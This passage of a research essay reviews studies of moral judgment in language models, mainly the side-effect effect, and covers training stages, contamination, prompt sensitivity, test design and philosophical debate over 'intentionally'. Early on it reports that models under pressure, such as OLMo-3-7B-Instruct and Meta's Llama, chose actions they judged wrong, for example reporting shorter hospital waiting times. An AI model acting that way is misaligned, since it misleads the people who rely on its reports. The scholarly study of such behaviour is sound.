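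Later researchers could use OLMo, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases at successive stages of training. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how often a model under pressure chooses an action that it judges wrong when someone else is in the same position. In one scenario, an office worker at a hospital is told that jobs depend on reporting a shorter average waiting time. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct acted against its own judgment in about one in five scenarios, more often than when the pressure was removed. This difference was already present after instruction tuning. DPO did not enlarge it, and a final stage of reinforcement learning had at most a small effect.

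Instruction tuning also mattered most in two other comparisons. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that instruction tuning generally sets the values that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models express, and that preference training rarely changes them. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that neither DPO nor the last stage of training made a systematic difference to OLMo 3's risky choices.

Preference training may matter more for how models respond to social pressure. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tested how well earlier stages of OLMo 3 predict which moral judgments the finished model will give up when pressed. For the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, the gain in prediction was 0.02 from the base model, 0.55 from the instruction-tuned model and 0.91 from the DPO model. Some of this increase is expected, since a model late in training has less left to change.

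None of these studies measured the side-effect effect. If it follows the more common pattern, most of it should appear during instruction tuning and little during preference training. But instruction tuning is also when a model learns to answer questions reliably. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), instruction tuning cut OLMo-2-7B's failures on a recall task unrelated to morality from 194 to 58 out of 400, and the later stages only reduced them to 48. A jump in the side-effect effect after instruction tuning could therefore mean that the model learned the asymmetry from the sample answers, or that it already had the asymmetry and began to express it.

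### The base model or the training data?

One way to separate these possibilities is to give the same fine-tuning to different base models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this with OLMo-7B and T5-11B in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned each model separately on its own instruction data and on the other's, using three random seeds for each combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases. Models trained on the same instruction data should have similar biases if the biases come from that data, whereas biases that come from pretraining should be similar in models with the same base.

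The base model affected bias scores more than the instruction data did. Measured across 32 bias scores, models with the same base were an average distance of 1.18 apart, and models with different bases were 1.33 apart. The averages were 1.24 for models that shared instruction data and 1.28 for models that didn't. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

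Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky therefore distinguish a latent bias, which a model acquires in pretraining, from the observed bias in its answers. On this account, a base model that scores near zero can still determine which bias appears after fine-tuning. For example, one measure of belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, was close to zero in both base models. After each model's original fine-tuning, it was −0.32 in OLMo and 0.50 in T5. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, the score stayed negative in most versions of OLMo and positive in most versions of T5.

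This makes it more plausible that the side-effect effect comes at least partly from pretraining, but the evidence is indirect. The differences in distance are small, and the main experiment used only two base models, which also differ in architecture. The experiment varied only instruction tuning, so it provides little evidence about preference training.

Different fine-tuning can also make the same base model behave differently. Meta and Ai2 both fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and Reblitz-Richardson found that Meta's version acted against its own judgment under pressure, while Ai2's version, Tulu 3, showed no detectable tendency to do so. Nobody can yet tell whether pretraining or fine-tuning makes the side-effect effect larger in Gemma than in Llama, because the two families differ in both.

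*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) provides the best evidence that chat training can add a moral bias. It compares three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's chat version, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the chat version strongly preferred inaction in moral dilemmas and tended to answer "no" even when rewording the question reversed what "no" meant. The base model and Centaur showed neither bias.

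Centaur learned to answer the kind of question that psychologists ask, so its lack of bias is less likely to be a failure to follow the task. This suggests that Meta's chat training introduced the two biases. Centaur might still show the side-effect effect, because people show it strongly and Centaur learned from their answers. If it rated harmful side effects as more intentional in the 80 stories, the effect would not require chat training.

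## Do these tests show moral sensitivity or familiarity with the wording?

Textbooks, journal articles and blog posts retell the story of Knobe's chairman, usually with the finding that most people say he harmed the environment intentionally in one version but did not help it intentionally in the other. If a model was trained on a large part of the internet, its training data probably includes both the story and the finding many times, so the model could give the usual answer without judging the case. When a model's training data includes a test or its answers, researchers call the problem contamination.

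GPT-4's answers about the chairman fit this explanation quite well. It called the harm intentional in every run, whereas 82% of Knobe's participants did. A model that had learned only the summary "people call the harm intentional" would answer this consistently, but so would a model with a firm judgment of its own, so we can't tell from these answers which kind of model GPT-4 is.

Familiarity could also hide an asymmetry. A model may recognise the chairman, or two drivers like John and Paul, as standard examples of bias and give the even-handed answer that often accompanies them. It might still blame unlucky people more in cases it has never seen. Equal ratings on a famous case are therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the asymmetry.

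Recall of one famous story cannot explain all the earlier results. Fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Gemma models rated harmful side effects as more intentional across 80 much less well-known stories, and the story about Ms Russel's strawberry farm is also little known. However, the story about Bill's gadget follows the same pattern as the chairman story, in which the agent knows about a side effect and does not care about it at all. A model could have learned how people answer stories of that form, or it could be reacting to single words such as "harm". To test these possibilities, a researcher has to vary a story's meaning separately from its wording.

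### Similar words, different meaning

Changing a word or two can reverse the meaning of a story while leaving the rest of the text the same. In the chairman case, the vice-president could say that the program will not harm the environment, and the program could harm it anyway. The chairman would not have foreseen the harm, so anyone who followed the story should call it unintentional. A model that matched the text to the well-known answer would still call the harm intentional.

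Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, made changes of this kind to 30 one-sentence descriptions of good and bad acts. The descriptions came from a set of 464 on which GPT-3.5's ratings had correlated with people's at 0.95. 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded descriptions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). GPT-3.5, a mini version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur each rated both versions ten times. The table gives average ratings for five of the acts.

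| Original act → reworded act | People | GPT-4 (mini) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon → running on the course, in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Shielding a partner → money from falling debris | 3.12 → 0.00 | 4.00 → 3.85 |
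| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Across all 30 acts, the rewording changed people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points and GPT-4's by 0.42. GPT-4's ratings of the original and reworded acts correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.54 for people, so it rated most of the reworded acts much as it had rated the originals. GPT-3.5's ratings changed by 0.75 points, Llama's by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25. The last two changes were a little over half as large as people's. Centaur is a Llama model trained further on people's answers in psychology experiments, but this training evidently had not improved its ability to follow changes of meaning much beyond Llama's.

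All four models' ratings of the original acts correlated almost perfectly with people's (0.97 to 0.99), but this shows little more than that the models can tell good acts, such as rescuing a kitten, from bad ones, such as whipping a pony. People's average ratings cluster around 3 for the good acts and around −3 for the bad ones, so a program that simply rated every good act 4 and every bad act −4 would also have a correlation of about 0.99 with people.

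The experiment does not prove that GPT-4 had memorised the ratings. GPT-4 might have read "shave" as a misprint for "shame", even though the instructions warned that strange details were not errors. The models tested are also well behind the best ones of late 2026, and they were asked how ethical an act was, not how intentional or blameworthy. We still don't know whether a current model would overlook the word "not" in the chairman case, though this would be easy to check.

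### Labels, formats and narrators

The opposite kind of test changes something that should make no difference. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an earlier study with a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat. The study used dilemmas in which a driverless car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups, and its conclusion was that models prefer to spare certain kinds of people. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed.

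A preference for a label can look like a moral preference if the options are unevenly arranged. If "Case 2" spared the younger group in 60% of the dilemmas, for example, a model that always answered "Case 2" would seem to favour the young. Oh and Demberg found such an imbalance in the earlier study's dilemmas, and balancing the set removed some of the models' preferences. In simpler cases with no conflict of values, accuracy stayed high when the prompt changed. Labels therefore seem to matter most when a model has no strong preference between the options.

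This worry is smaller for the chairman case. A model biased toward answering "yes" would call both the harm and the help intentional, so a fixed bias toward one answer cannot produce the asymmetry. It can still hide the asymmetry or distort its size, as happened when GPT-3.5's praise for the chairman depended on the order of the options.

In March 2026, van Nuenen and Sachdeva reported a much larger test of blame in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They took 2,939 posts from the same kind of Reddit forum that supplied stories for SAB-Bench, and asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault. They then altered the posts or the instructions and counted how often the verdict changed.

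Small edits, such as a different weather detail, changed 7.5% of verdicts, no more than the roughly 8% that changed when the models judged the same text again. Retelling the conflict in a different voice changed 24.3%, and a third-person retelling had the largest effect. Some of these changes are reasonable, because people who describe their own quarrels have a reason to slant the story, so a reader may trust a third-person account more. But a model that judges from the same facts should not change its verdict about a quarter of the time.

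Remarks about the narrator's attitude could also affect the verdicts. In one post, a man tries to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When he ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he was at fault, three of the four models changed their verdicts to blame him. The chairman's "I don't care at all" is a much stronger remark, which is another reason to test the side-effect effect without it.

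The format of the question made the largest difference. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used three alternative formats for 1,200 cases: the model explained its view before giving a verdict, received the instructions in a separate system message, or received only the story with no request for a verdict. All three formats led to the same verdict in only 35.7% of model-case combinations.

That figure exaggerates how unstable the models would be on ordinary cases:

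- A language model had to classify the free answers, and two people who checked a sample of them chose the same category only 66.1% of the time. Some of the mismatches must be errors of classification.
- The sample contained equal numbers of cases for each of GPT-4.1's four original verdicts. Verdicts that blame everyone or no one are the least stable, and they made up half of this sample. In the full set, more than half of all verdicts blamed the other person, and those are the most stable.
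- Without the free answers, the models were more consistent. On unaltered posts, 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same across the original format and the two other structured ones.

The free answers still matter for research on blame. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when they had to start with a verdict, but in only 9.2% when nobody asked for one. The vignette experiments required a number for blame, so a rating of 6 out of 7 shows how a model responds when it has to rate blame. In an ordinary conversation, the same model might offer the agent sympathy and practical advice. Longer reasoning did not remove the problem, as four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts.

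Anger is less obviously irrelevant to blame, because anger at a driver may be a response to what he did. In *Sparks of Rationality*, anger unrelated to the case tended to raise models' ratings of blame and punishment. The study either told the model to imagine a feeling or added a pattern associated with that feeling to the model's hidden states.

The models' resemblance to angry people could come from familiarity. A model told to act angry may reason that angry people punish more and answer to match, and *Sparks of Rationality* describes such reasoning in models given this kind of instruction. Effects from changing a model's hidden states are harder to explain as acting, because the model isn't told to act angry. The experiment also used altered vignettes to reduce contamination, and emotions had less stable effects on these judgments than on structured choices such as gambles. The vignettes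 leave more room for interpretation, which may explain the instability without appeal to memory.

### When people disagree about what is relevant

Varying an irrelevant feature is a useful test only if people agree that the feature is irrelevant. In *Road rage against the machine* (2025), GPT-4 blamed driverless cars more than human drivers for identical harm, as people in the United States and China had done in earlier experiments. GPT-3.5 did not show this asymmetry in those cases. Models and people also showed it in a new crash story that was unlikely to be in the training data, so it is less likely that the models were recalling a published answer.

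People disagree about whether this asymmetry is a bias. One reason to call it a bias is that the two cars did the same thing and caused the same injury, and a car can't be malicious or careless, so it is odd to blame it more than a person. But blaming the car may be a way of blaming the company that built it. A company can test its software before selling it, and one fault may be repeated in thousands of cars, so it might be reasonable to expect more from the company than from one tired driver.

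GPT-4 also rated the driverless cars as more causally responsible. This is harder to defend, because holding companies to higher standards affects how much blame they deserve but not how much their cars contributed to a crash. A test could ask separately about the car, its maker and its owner. If the extra blame went to the maker, GPT-4's answers would look more like a view about companies than a prejudice against machines.

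### Why 100 runs are not 100 people

GPT-3.5 tends to answer questions on which people disagree as if each had a single correct answer, which Park and colleagues call the "correct answer" effect. Its near-unanimous blame and praise for the chairman are an example. The mini version of GPT-4 behaved similarly in Schröder and colleagues' experiment. It approved of the campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners almost equally strongly in every run, with a standard deviation of 0.07, while people's ratings had a standard deviation of 2.93, the largest for any act in the study.

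Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured the spread of verdicts with normalised entropy. If a model gives verdict k in a share p(k) of its runs and there are K possible verdicts, then

entropy = −(1/log K) Σ p(k) log p(k).

The result is 0 if every run gives the same verdict and 1 if the runs are spread evenly across all possible verdicts. With five possible verdicts, a model that gives the same verdict in 14 of 15 runs scores 0.15. DeepSeek V3 averaged 0.157 and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043.

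Repeating one prompt measures only the randomness in how a model picks its words, so consistent verdicts across runs don't show that it has a stable opinion. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs of the original prompt for 96.1% of posts, but moving the same instructions to the system message changed 39% of its verdicts in a set of 100 posts. That set overrepresents the unstable cases, though the gap is much too large for that to explain all of it.

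Repeated runs of one model share the same parameters and training data. If the model misreads the story or repeats an answer it learned from a textbook, it will probably do so in every run, and more runs will only make the result look more certain. One person's oddities matter little to the average of a hundred people, because people differ in upbringing, experience and how they read the story. To draw conclusions about models in general, a researcher needs several models from different developers, and even these may have learned from much of the same text.

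### Testing what changes a model's answer

If matching the usual answer proves so little, researchers can look at what makes the answer change. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a *Nature* paper by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others, proposes this approach. It recommends adversarial evaluations, which try to break an apparent competence, and confirmatory ones, which look for positive evidence of it. According to UAB Reporter, the questions should be new to the models, such as a case of artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. The roadmap is partly a response to what *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes as the "facsimile problem", in which a model reproduces the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it.

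The argument is that a memorized answer applies only to a particular text. If a researcher writes a new case and changes only whether the agent could have known of the danger, the model has no memorized answer for how much to lower its blame rating. A model that adjusts its rating correctly across many such changes, and doesn't adjust it when only a label or the weather changes, is probably responding to whether the agent could have known. It may have learned to do this from human writing, as people do, but the test is whether it can do it in new cases.

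Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested an earlier step, noticing the morally relevant features of a case. Most published vignettes make this easy because the writer has removed irrelevant details and used loaded words like "steal". Kilov and colleagues asked six models and ordinary people to list the relevant features, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Other people then compared pairs of answers without a fixed marking scheme.

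On 12 published vignettes, no model did worse than people on any of the five tasks, and four did better at identifying the relevant features. On 12 new stories with irrelevant details and less loaded language, three of the six did worse than people at this task and none did better. The scores are log-odds, so a score of s above the human answers means that judges prefer the model with probability

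1/(1 + exp(−s)).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 to −0.35, so judges would prefer its list of features to the human one in 53% of comparisons for the old vignettes and 41% for the new ones.

Contamination may have caused this drop, but moral features were also harder to pick out in the new stories, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The results also call for caution because professional philosophers did no better than other people on any task, so either their training does not help with such cases or the judges could not recognise better answers. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that irrelevant noise changed how many features eight models listed but had much less effect on the moral content of the lists.

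A model can also agree with people about a case but respond differently when the case changes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking a moral rule and varied the circumstances. For instance, the person in danger became a relative instead of a stranger. Their measure is

shift = P(break the rule, changed case) − P(break the rule, original case).

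Sauter and Schirmer measured how much changes to a story shifted a model's willingness to break a rule. If a model would smuggle medicine for a stranger in 30% of runs and for its own family in 40%, the shift is 10 percentage points. They averaged over three forms of the question, both orders of the options and ten repetitions, so that a preference for a label would mostly cancel out. The changes made nearly all the models more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 points. On average, the models shifted most when the story spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, while people shifted most when it involved someone close to them. GPT-4o Mini and OpenHermes, an older open model, were among the models that came closest to people. GPT-4o Mini agreed with people on 65% of the original cases and OpenHermes on 35%, but OpenHermes's shifts were closer to people's for two of the three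 kinds of change.

However, a model can be sensitive to the details of a case and still judge it badly. A model that excused every crime committed for a relative would change its judgments sharply whenever a relative was involved. A test therefore needs a prior judgment about which features should matter, and in which direction. This is fairly uncontroversial for intention, foresight and negligence, and it is obvious that option labels shouldn't matter. But people disagree about whether outcomes should matter, and about whether harmful and helpful side effects should be judged differently. A good test can use the agreed features to check whether a model is judging the cases at all, and then measure the disputed ones separately.

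### A better test

The cases have to be new, and the researcher should keep them off the internet until the testing is over. Suppose that Dana manages a theatre and uses a new fluid in the fog machine. Leo, one of the actors, has asthma. The story has four versions of Dana's state of mind:

- Dana wants Leo to have an asthma attack and uses the fluid to cause one.
- Dana expects the fluid to cause an attack, but uses it only because the fog looks better.
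- Dana expects no problem because she has not read the warning on the container.
- Dana expects no problem because the supplier put the wrong label on the container, and she could not have known.

Each version has two endings, which makes eight cases. A draught carries the fog either towards Leo, who has an attack, or away from him, and he is fine. The draught is a matter of luck in every case. Unlike the usual four-case design, this design separates wanting a harm from expecting it, and negligence from innocent ignorance. To test the side-effect effect, another version has Dana expect the fog to clear Leo's blocked nose, which it does, but she cares only about how the fog looks.

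The researcher then writes several paraphrases of each version, some without words such as "harm", "help" and "accident". A few versions should keep nearly all the words but change the meaning, for example by saying that Dana has read the warning. In a non-moral control, the fog harms or helps the shine of an old prop that the theatre is about to throw away. The researcher asks about intention, blame, wrongness and the risk of an attack in separate conversations, so that one rating cannot influence the next, and uses another conversation to check whether the model understood what Dana expected.

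New stories and paraphrases are worth more than repeated runs. Suppose that the gap in blame varies between stories with a standard deviation of τ, between paraphrases of the same story with ω, and between runs with σ. With S stories, F paraphrases of each and R runs of each paraphrase, the standard error of the average gap is

√(τ²/S + ω²/(SF) + σ²/(SFR)).

As an invented example, if the gap has a standard deviation of 1 point between stories (τ), 0.6 between wordings of the same story (ω) and 0.3 between runs of the same wording (σ), measuring it 100 times with one wording of one story gives a standard error of 1.17 points. Measuring it once with each of five paraphrases of 20 stories takes the same number of runs and gives a standard error of 0.23. σ is often small for language models, so repeating the same wording often adds little precision.

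Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results:

| | The model repeats a learned answer | The model reacts to certain words | The model responds to the moral features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New stories | The asymmetry is much smaller than in the chairman case | It remains if the words remain | It remains |
| Paraphrases without the usual words | It stays small | It shrinks | It remains |
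| Similar words, different meaning | A familiar story keeps its old answer | The rating hardly changes | The rating changes with the meaning |
| Non-moral control | No asymmetry, unless the form of the story is familiar | An asymmetry | Little or no asymmetry |

The explanations can be true at the same time. A model might understand intention well and still recite the answer to the chairman case. If its blame ratings fell steadily across Dana's four states of mind, that would be good evidence that it understands intention, however it answered the chairman case. If the ratings instead changed mainly with the order of the scale or the place of the instructions, they would mostly reflect how the prompt was written, and none of the three explanations would have much support.

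People and models should judge the same cases, in both between-subjects and within-subjects versions. In the between-subjects version, the question about risk helps to detect hindsight. If a model blames Dana equally for both outcomes in the within-subjects version, its judgment may reflect the fact that her conduct was the same, or only familiarity with a standard puzzle about luck. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could search the model's written reasoning for terms such as "moral luck" and compare its judgments of Dana with its judgments of two drunk drivers. A model that treats only the drivers equally has probably learned what to say about that example.

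## Is the side-effect effect a mistake?

Raimondi and colleagues treat the side-effect effect as a bias, and they found a way to switch it off in three models. Switching it off improves a model only if people are wrong to call the chairman's harm intentional and his help unintentional. Philosophers and psychologists have disagreed about this since Knobe published the case, and some think people are using "intentionally" correctly.

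### Why the answers look inconsistent

The chairman has the same knowledge, goal and declared indifference in both versions. If "intentionally" describes only his state of mind, both versions should get the same answer.

This argument doesn't settle which answer is wrong. If knowingly bringing about a result is enough to make it intentional, the chairman helped the environment intentionally, and most people are wrong about the help. If a person must also aim at the result, the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, and most people are wrong about the harm. Writers who call the effect a bias usually take the second view.

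Lymer and Blomberg (2019), in *Experimental philosophy, ethnomethodology, and intentional action*, question the premise that the two versions differ only in whether the side effect is good or bad. They analysed the wording closely and found many other differences. The chairman's "I don't care" could matter, for example, because it dismisses a warning in one version but is an odd reply to good news in the other.

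People who judge both versions still tend to answer them differently. In *Does emotion mediate the relationship between an action's moral status and its intentional status?*, Young, Cushman and colleagues (2006) presented both to 936 website visitors. The harm was called intentional by 80.2% and the help by 9.4%, while 72.1% called the harm intentional but not the help. By contrast, most people who saw both endings of the flood story blamed the two farm owners equally. However, the website visitors answered 19 other moral questions in the same session, so many may not have compared the two chairmen directly.

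### The wish to blame

On one account, people's dislike of what the chairman did distorts their judgment of his state of mind. The psychologist Mark Alicke had already found something similar in 1992. According to The Psychologist, people were more likely to blame a speeding driver for causing an accident if he was rushing home to hide cocaine rather than an anniversary present. The philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer applied the idea to the chairman and suggested that an emotional reaction to the harm biases people's use of "intentionally".

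If emotion produces the effect, people with blunted emotions should show less of it. Young and colleagues tested seven patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps to process emotion, or to its connections. All seven called the harm intentional and two also called the help intentional, so five showed the usual asymmetry, almost the same share as among healthy people. The sample is tiny, though. Even if the damage had removed the effect, five patients who answered the two cases differently by chance would all differ in the same direction about one time in sixteen.

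A later study reached the opposite result. Starita, Degni and colleagues (2025), in *Lesion to the vmPFC abolishes intentionality (mis)attribution in the Knobe effect*, asked 11 patients with damage to the same area and 23 healthy people to judge 20 stories, ten with harmful side effects and ten with helpful ones. These came from the same set of 80 stories that Raimondi and colleagues gave to language models. The ratings of intentionality ran from 0 to 10:

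| | Harmful side effects | Helpful side effects | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy people | 8.69 | 6.18 | 2.51 |
| Patients | 6.98 | 6.25 | 0.73 |

The patients' gap was significantly smaller than the healthy group's and did not differ significantly from zero. Nearly all of the change came from the harmful stories, as the emotional account predicts. The patients also had fewer of the brief rises in skin conductance that accompany arousal. Starita and colleagues note that the earlier study used only two scenarios and yes-or-no answers, which can hide a change in strength. That makes their own study the better test, but 11 patients are too few to distinguish a weaker effect from none, so the word "abolishes" is too strong.

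It is harder to conclude from this result that healthy people are mistaken. Starita and colleagues describe the patients as paradoxically more accurate, which assumes that the harm was unintentional. But the patients still rated harmful side effects almost 7 out of 10 for intentionality, so on that assumption they were also wrong. Their moral judgments also differed less between good and bad side effects than the healthy group's did, so anyone who thinks that "intentionally" properly depends on moral judgment would also expect a smaller gap in their intentionality ratings. Emotion might distort people's view of the chairman, or it might help them notice what was bad about his decision.

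Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde found in 2017 that professional judges also show the effect, and that they are more inclined to call a harm intentional when it is severe. This is a serious problem for the courts, because criminal law often distinguishes between aiming at a harm and merely knowing about it. A judge who calls a foreseen harm intentional because it is bad ignores this distinction in the cases where it matters, which is an error by the law's own definition. Ordinary speakers have not adopted that definition, so the result does not show that they are making the same error.

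The main difficulty for the emotional account is that the effect does not seem to require anything blameworthy. In a later experiment about the colour of a product, people also called breaking a harmless convention more intentional than following one. A defender could plausibly reply that emotion only strengthens an effect that has another source, but would then have to give up the claim that the whole asymmetry is a distortion.

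### "Intentionally" as a way of blaming

In 2004, the philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman proposed a different error account, in which people may judge the chairman's intention correctly but not answer the question they were asked. "He didn't do it intentionally" often works as an excuse, so people who don't want to excuse the chairman for the harm say that he did it intentionally. In the help case there is nothing to excuse, so they have no such reason to say this. On this view, the experiments measure what people want to convey and reveal little about what they believe he intended.

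The account predicts that if people could blame the chairman in some other way, they would stop calling the harm intentional. Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood reported this result in 2021. They asked people to rate a long statement that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, but harmed it knowingly, was morally responsible and deserved blame. People agreed with it about as much as another group agreed that he had not intentionally helped the environment.

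The statement bundles several claims together, so people may have agreed with it because they wanted to blame him and overlooked the first part. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler (2022), in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, separated the claims in three experiments:

- 67 people ranked four statements that covered every combination of intentional or not and blameworthy or not. "Intentional and blameworthy" came first for 52.2% of them, and "not intentional but blameworthy" for 20.9%.
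- 250 people rated the same statements, either one each or all four together. Seeing all four gave people another way to blame the chairman, but it did not reduce agreement that he acted intentionally.
- 54 people first rated whether he was to blame for knowingly harming the environment, and then whether he had harmed it intentionally. Not one of them agreed with the first and disagreed with the second.

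These results count heavily against the idea that people secretly think the harm was unintentional. The second experiment also produced a puzzle. Half of the people who saw all four statements agreed both that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and was to blame, and that he did not harm it intentionally but was to blame. Carelessness explains only part of this, since just 10% agreed with both the first of these statements and one that denied everything in it.

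Sytsma and colleagues suggest that "intentionally" may have two meanings. In the narrow sense, people do something intentionally only if they want it or choose it as a means. In the wide sense, they also do something intentionally if they do it knowingly and in a way that deserves blame. The chairman's harm is then intentional only in the wide sense, and his help is intentional in neither. Someone who uses the wide sense throughout would give the usual answers without contradicting themselves. It is still surprising that people would switch between the two senses while looking at a single list of statements.

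Ordinary writing provides some evidence for the wide sense. *The Side-Effect Effect and "Intentionally"* (2026) examined the word in a large collection of American English, where it occurs 7,511 times. It appeared mostly with violence, deception and other bad acts, and less than 10% of the time in positive contexts. Writers also used it with verbs such as "murder", which already imply intention. One explanation is that long association with bad acts makes "intentionally harmed" sound right and "intentionally helped" sound odd. Another is that the word's meaning has gradually changed to include blame.

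If "intentionally" only sounds right beside "harmed", the answer of a language model that learned from such text is a verbal habit and is little evidence about the chairman. If blame has become part of the word's meaning, the model is using the word as English speakers do, and its answer is correct in that sense.

The counts alone do not favour either explanation. People have more reason to ask whether a harm was deliberate than whether a kindness was, so the word could appear mostly with harms even if its meaning were neutral. Holton (2010) notes in *Norms and the Knobe effect* that the effect also occurs in other languages and in children as young as four. A peculiarity of the English word is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

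### Morality as part of the concept

Knobe argues that the answers are consistent because the concept of intentional action is not purely about the mind. In *Intentional Action in Folk Psychology*, he concluded after four experiments that considerations of good and bad play some role in it. In 2006 he also argued that the concept has purposes besides predicting and explaining behaviour. If one of these is to decide who deserves praise or blame, it is less surprising that people's moral views affect how they apply it.

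A later version of his theory, from 2010, explains how this might work. People compare the agent's attitude with the attitude that they would expect someone to have:

relative attitude = actual attitude − expected attitude.

Suppose attitudes run from −5 (strongly against) to +5 (strongly in favour), and the chairman's indifference is 0 in both versions. We might expect a decent person's attitude to be −3 towards harming the environment and +3 towards helping it. The chairman's attitude minus the decent person's is then 0 − (−3) = 3 for the harm and 0 − 3 = −3 for the help. He is more willing to harm the environment than he should be, and less keen to help it, so people call only the harm intentional.

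One objection is that this makes a question about one person's mind depend on somebody else's morals. If a conservationist and a property developer disagree about whether draining a swamp is bad, they may also disagree about whether the chairman drained it intentionally, even though they agree about everything he thought and wanted. Knobe can reply that words such as "cruel" and "reckless" work the same way, and that "intentionally" may be another such word. These words show that such a concept is possible, but people seem to expect "intentionally" to report a fact about the agent more than they expect "cruel" to.

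It is also unclear what evidence could settle whether morality is part of the concept or only interferes with its use. The philosopher Machery argues that the dispute cannot currently be resolved, because there is no agreed theory of what it takes to be competent with a concept. If that is right, even a perfect description of how people answer would not show whether their answers are correct.

### Breaking a norm and conforming to one

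Other philosophers try to explain the asymmetry without putting morality into the concept of intentional action. Holton's explanation relies on norms, which are rules or standards for how to act, such as the rule against damaging the environment. He proposes that people break a norm intentionally if they know they are breaking it and go ahead anyway, but conform to it intentionally only if they let it guide them. A driver who knowingly does 90 in a 50 zone breaks the speed limit intentionally, whatever her reason for hurrying. If she does 40 because her engine is failing, she obeys the limit, but not intentionally.

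The chairman similarly breaks a norm in one version and happens to conform to one in the other. On this account the usual answers are correct, and the effect reflects a real difference between the two versions. Critics can object that Knobe asked whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, which is a different question from whether he broke a norm intentionally. Holton needs people to apply their answer about the norm to the question about harm, and they may be wrong to do so. The judges' greater readiness to call severe harms intentional is also hard for his account to explain, since a person can knowingly break a norm by causing a mild harm too.

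Frank Hindriks, another philosopher, links the norm more closely to the agent's thinking. He holds that a side effect is intentional only if the agent saw it as a reason not to act and did not care. This would remove the apparent inconsistency, because the chairman ignores a reason against acting in the harm version and has no such reason in the help version. Two studies by Cova counted against this version of the account, though he thinks a better version can keep its central insight.

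The agent's awareness seems to matter. For *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance*, Kirfel and Phillips (2022) had people read stories from 12 earlier experiments on how norms affect judgments about causation, freedom, mental states and other matters. In one, a ship's captain saves himself in a storm by throwing cargo overboard. People normally consider him less forced to do it if there are stowaways in the cargo. Kirfel and Phillips added versions in which the agent doesn't know he is breaking a norm, such as one where the captain is unaware of the stowaways. In these versions, the effects of norms were much weaker overall. This fits the accounts of Holton and Hindriks. It also means that any distortion can't be just a reaction to a bad result, because a bad result alone doesn't produce the full effect.

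### What a broken norm reveals

Uttich and Lombrozo (2010), in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, argue that breaking a norm is evidence about an agent's mind. Following a norm tells us little about a person, since a speaker at a graduation ceremony wears a black gown because the occasion requires one. Wearing the same gown in a café would suggest an unusual desire or a mistaken belief, because someone who breaks a norm must have had a reason strong enough to outweigh it.

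An invented example makes the inference precise. Suppose that half of all chairmen care about the environment. The uncaring ones start a profitable program 90% of the time, whatever it does to the environment. The caring ones start a harmful program 20% of the time and a helpful one 95% of the time. If a chairman goes ahead, the probability that he is uncaring is

- harmful program: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82%
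- helpful program: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 49%.

People learn a good deal about the chairman when he starts the harmful program but almost nothing when he starts the helpful one. Those who answered differently in the two cases would then be reasoning well from the evidence.

To test this, Uttich and Lombrozo kept the side effect the same and changed the norm. In one pair of stories, the chairman approves a program with a 25% chance of harming the environment, and the harm occurs. The industry standard permits programs with a risk below 5% in one story and below 45% in the other, so he violates it only in the first. A parallel pair concerns an industry convention about the colour of a product. Across three sets of stories, 300 students rated a side effect as more intentional when it broke the norm, and the result was similar for moral norms and conventions.

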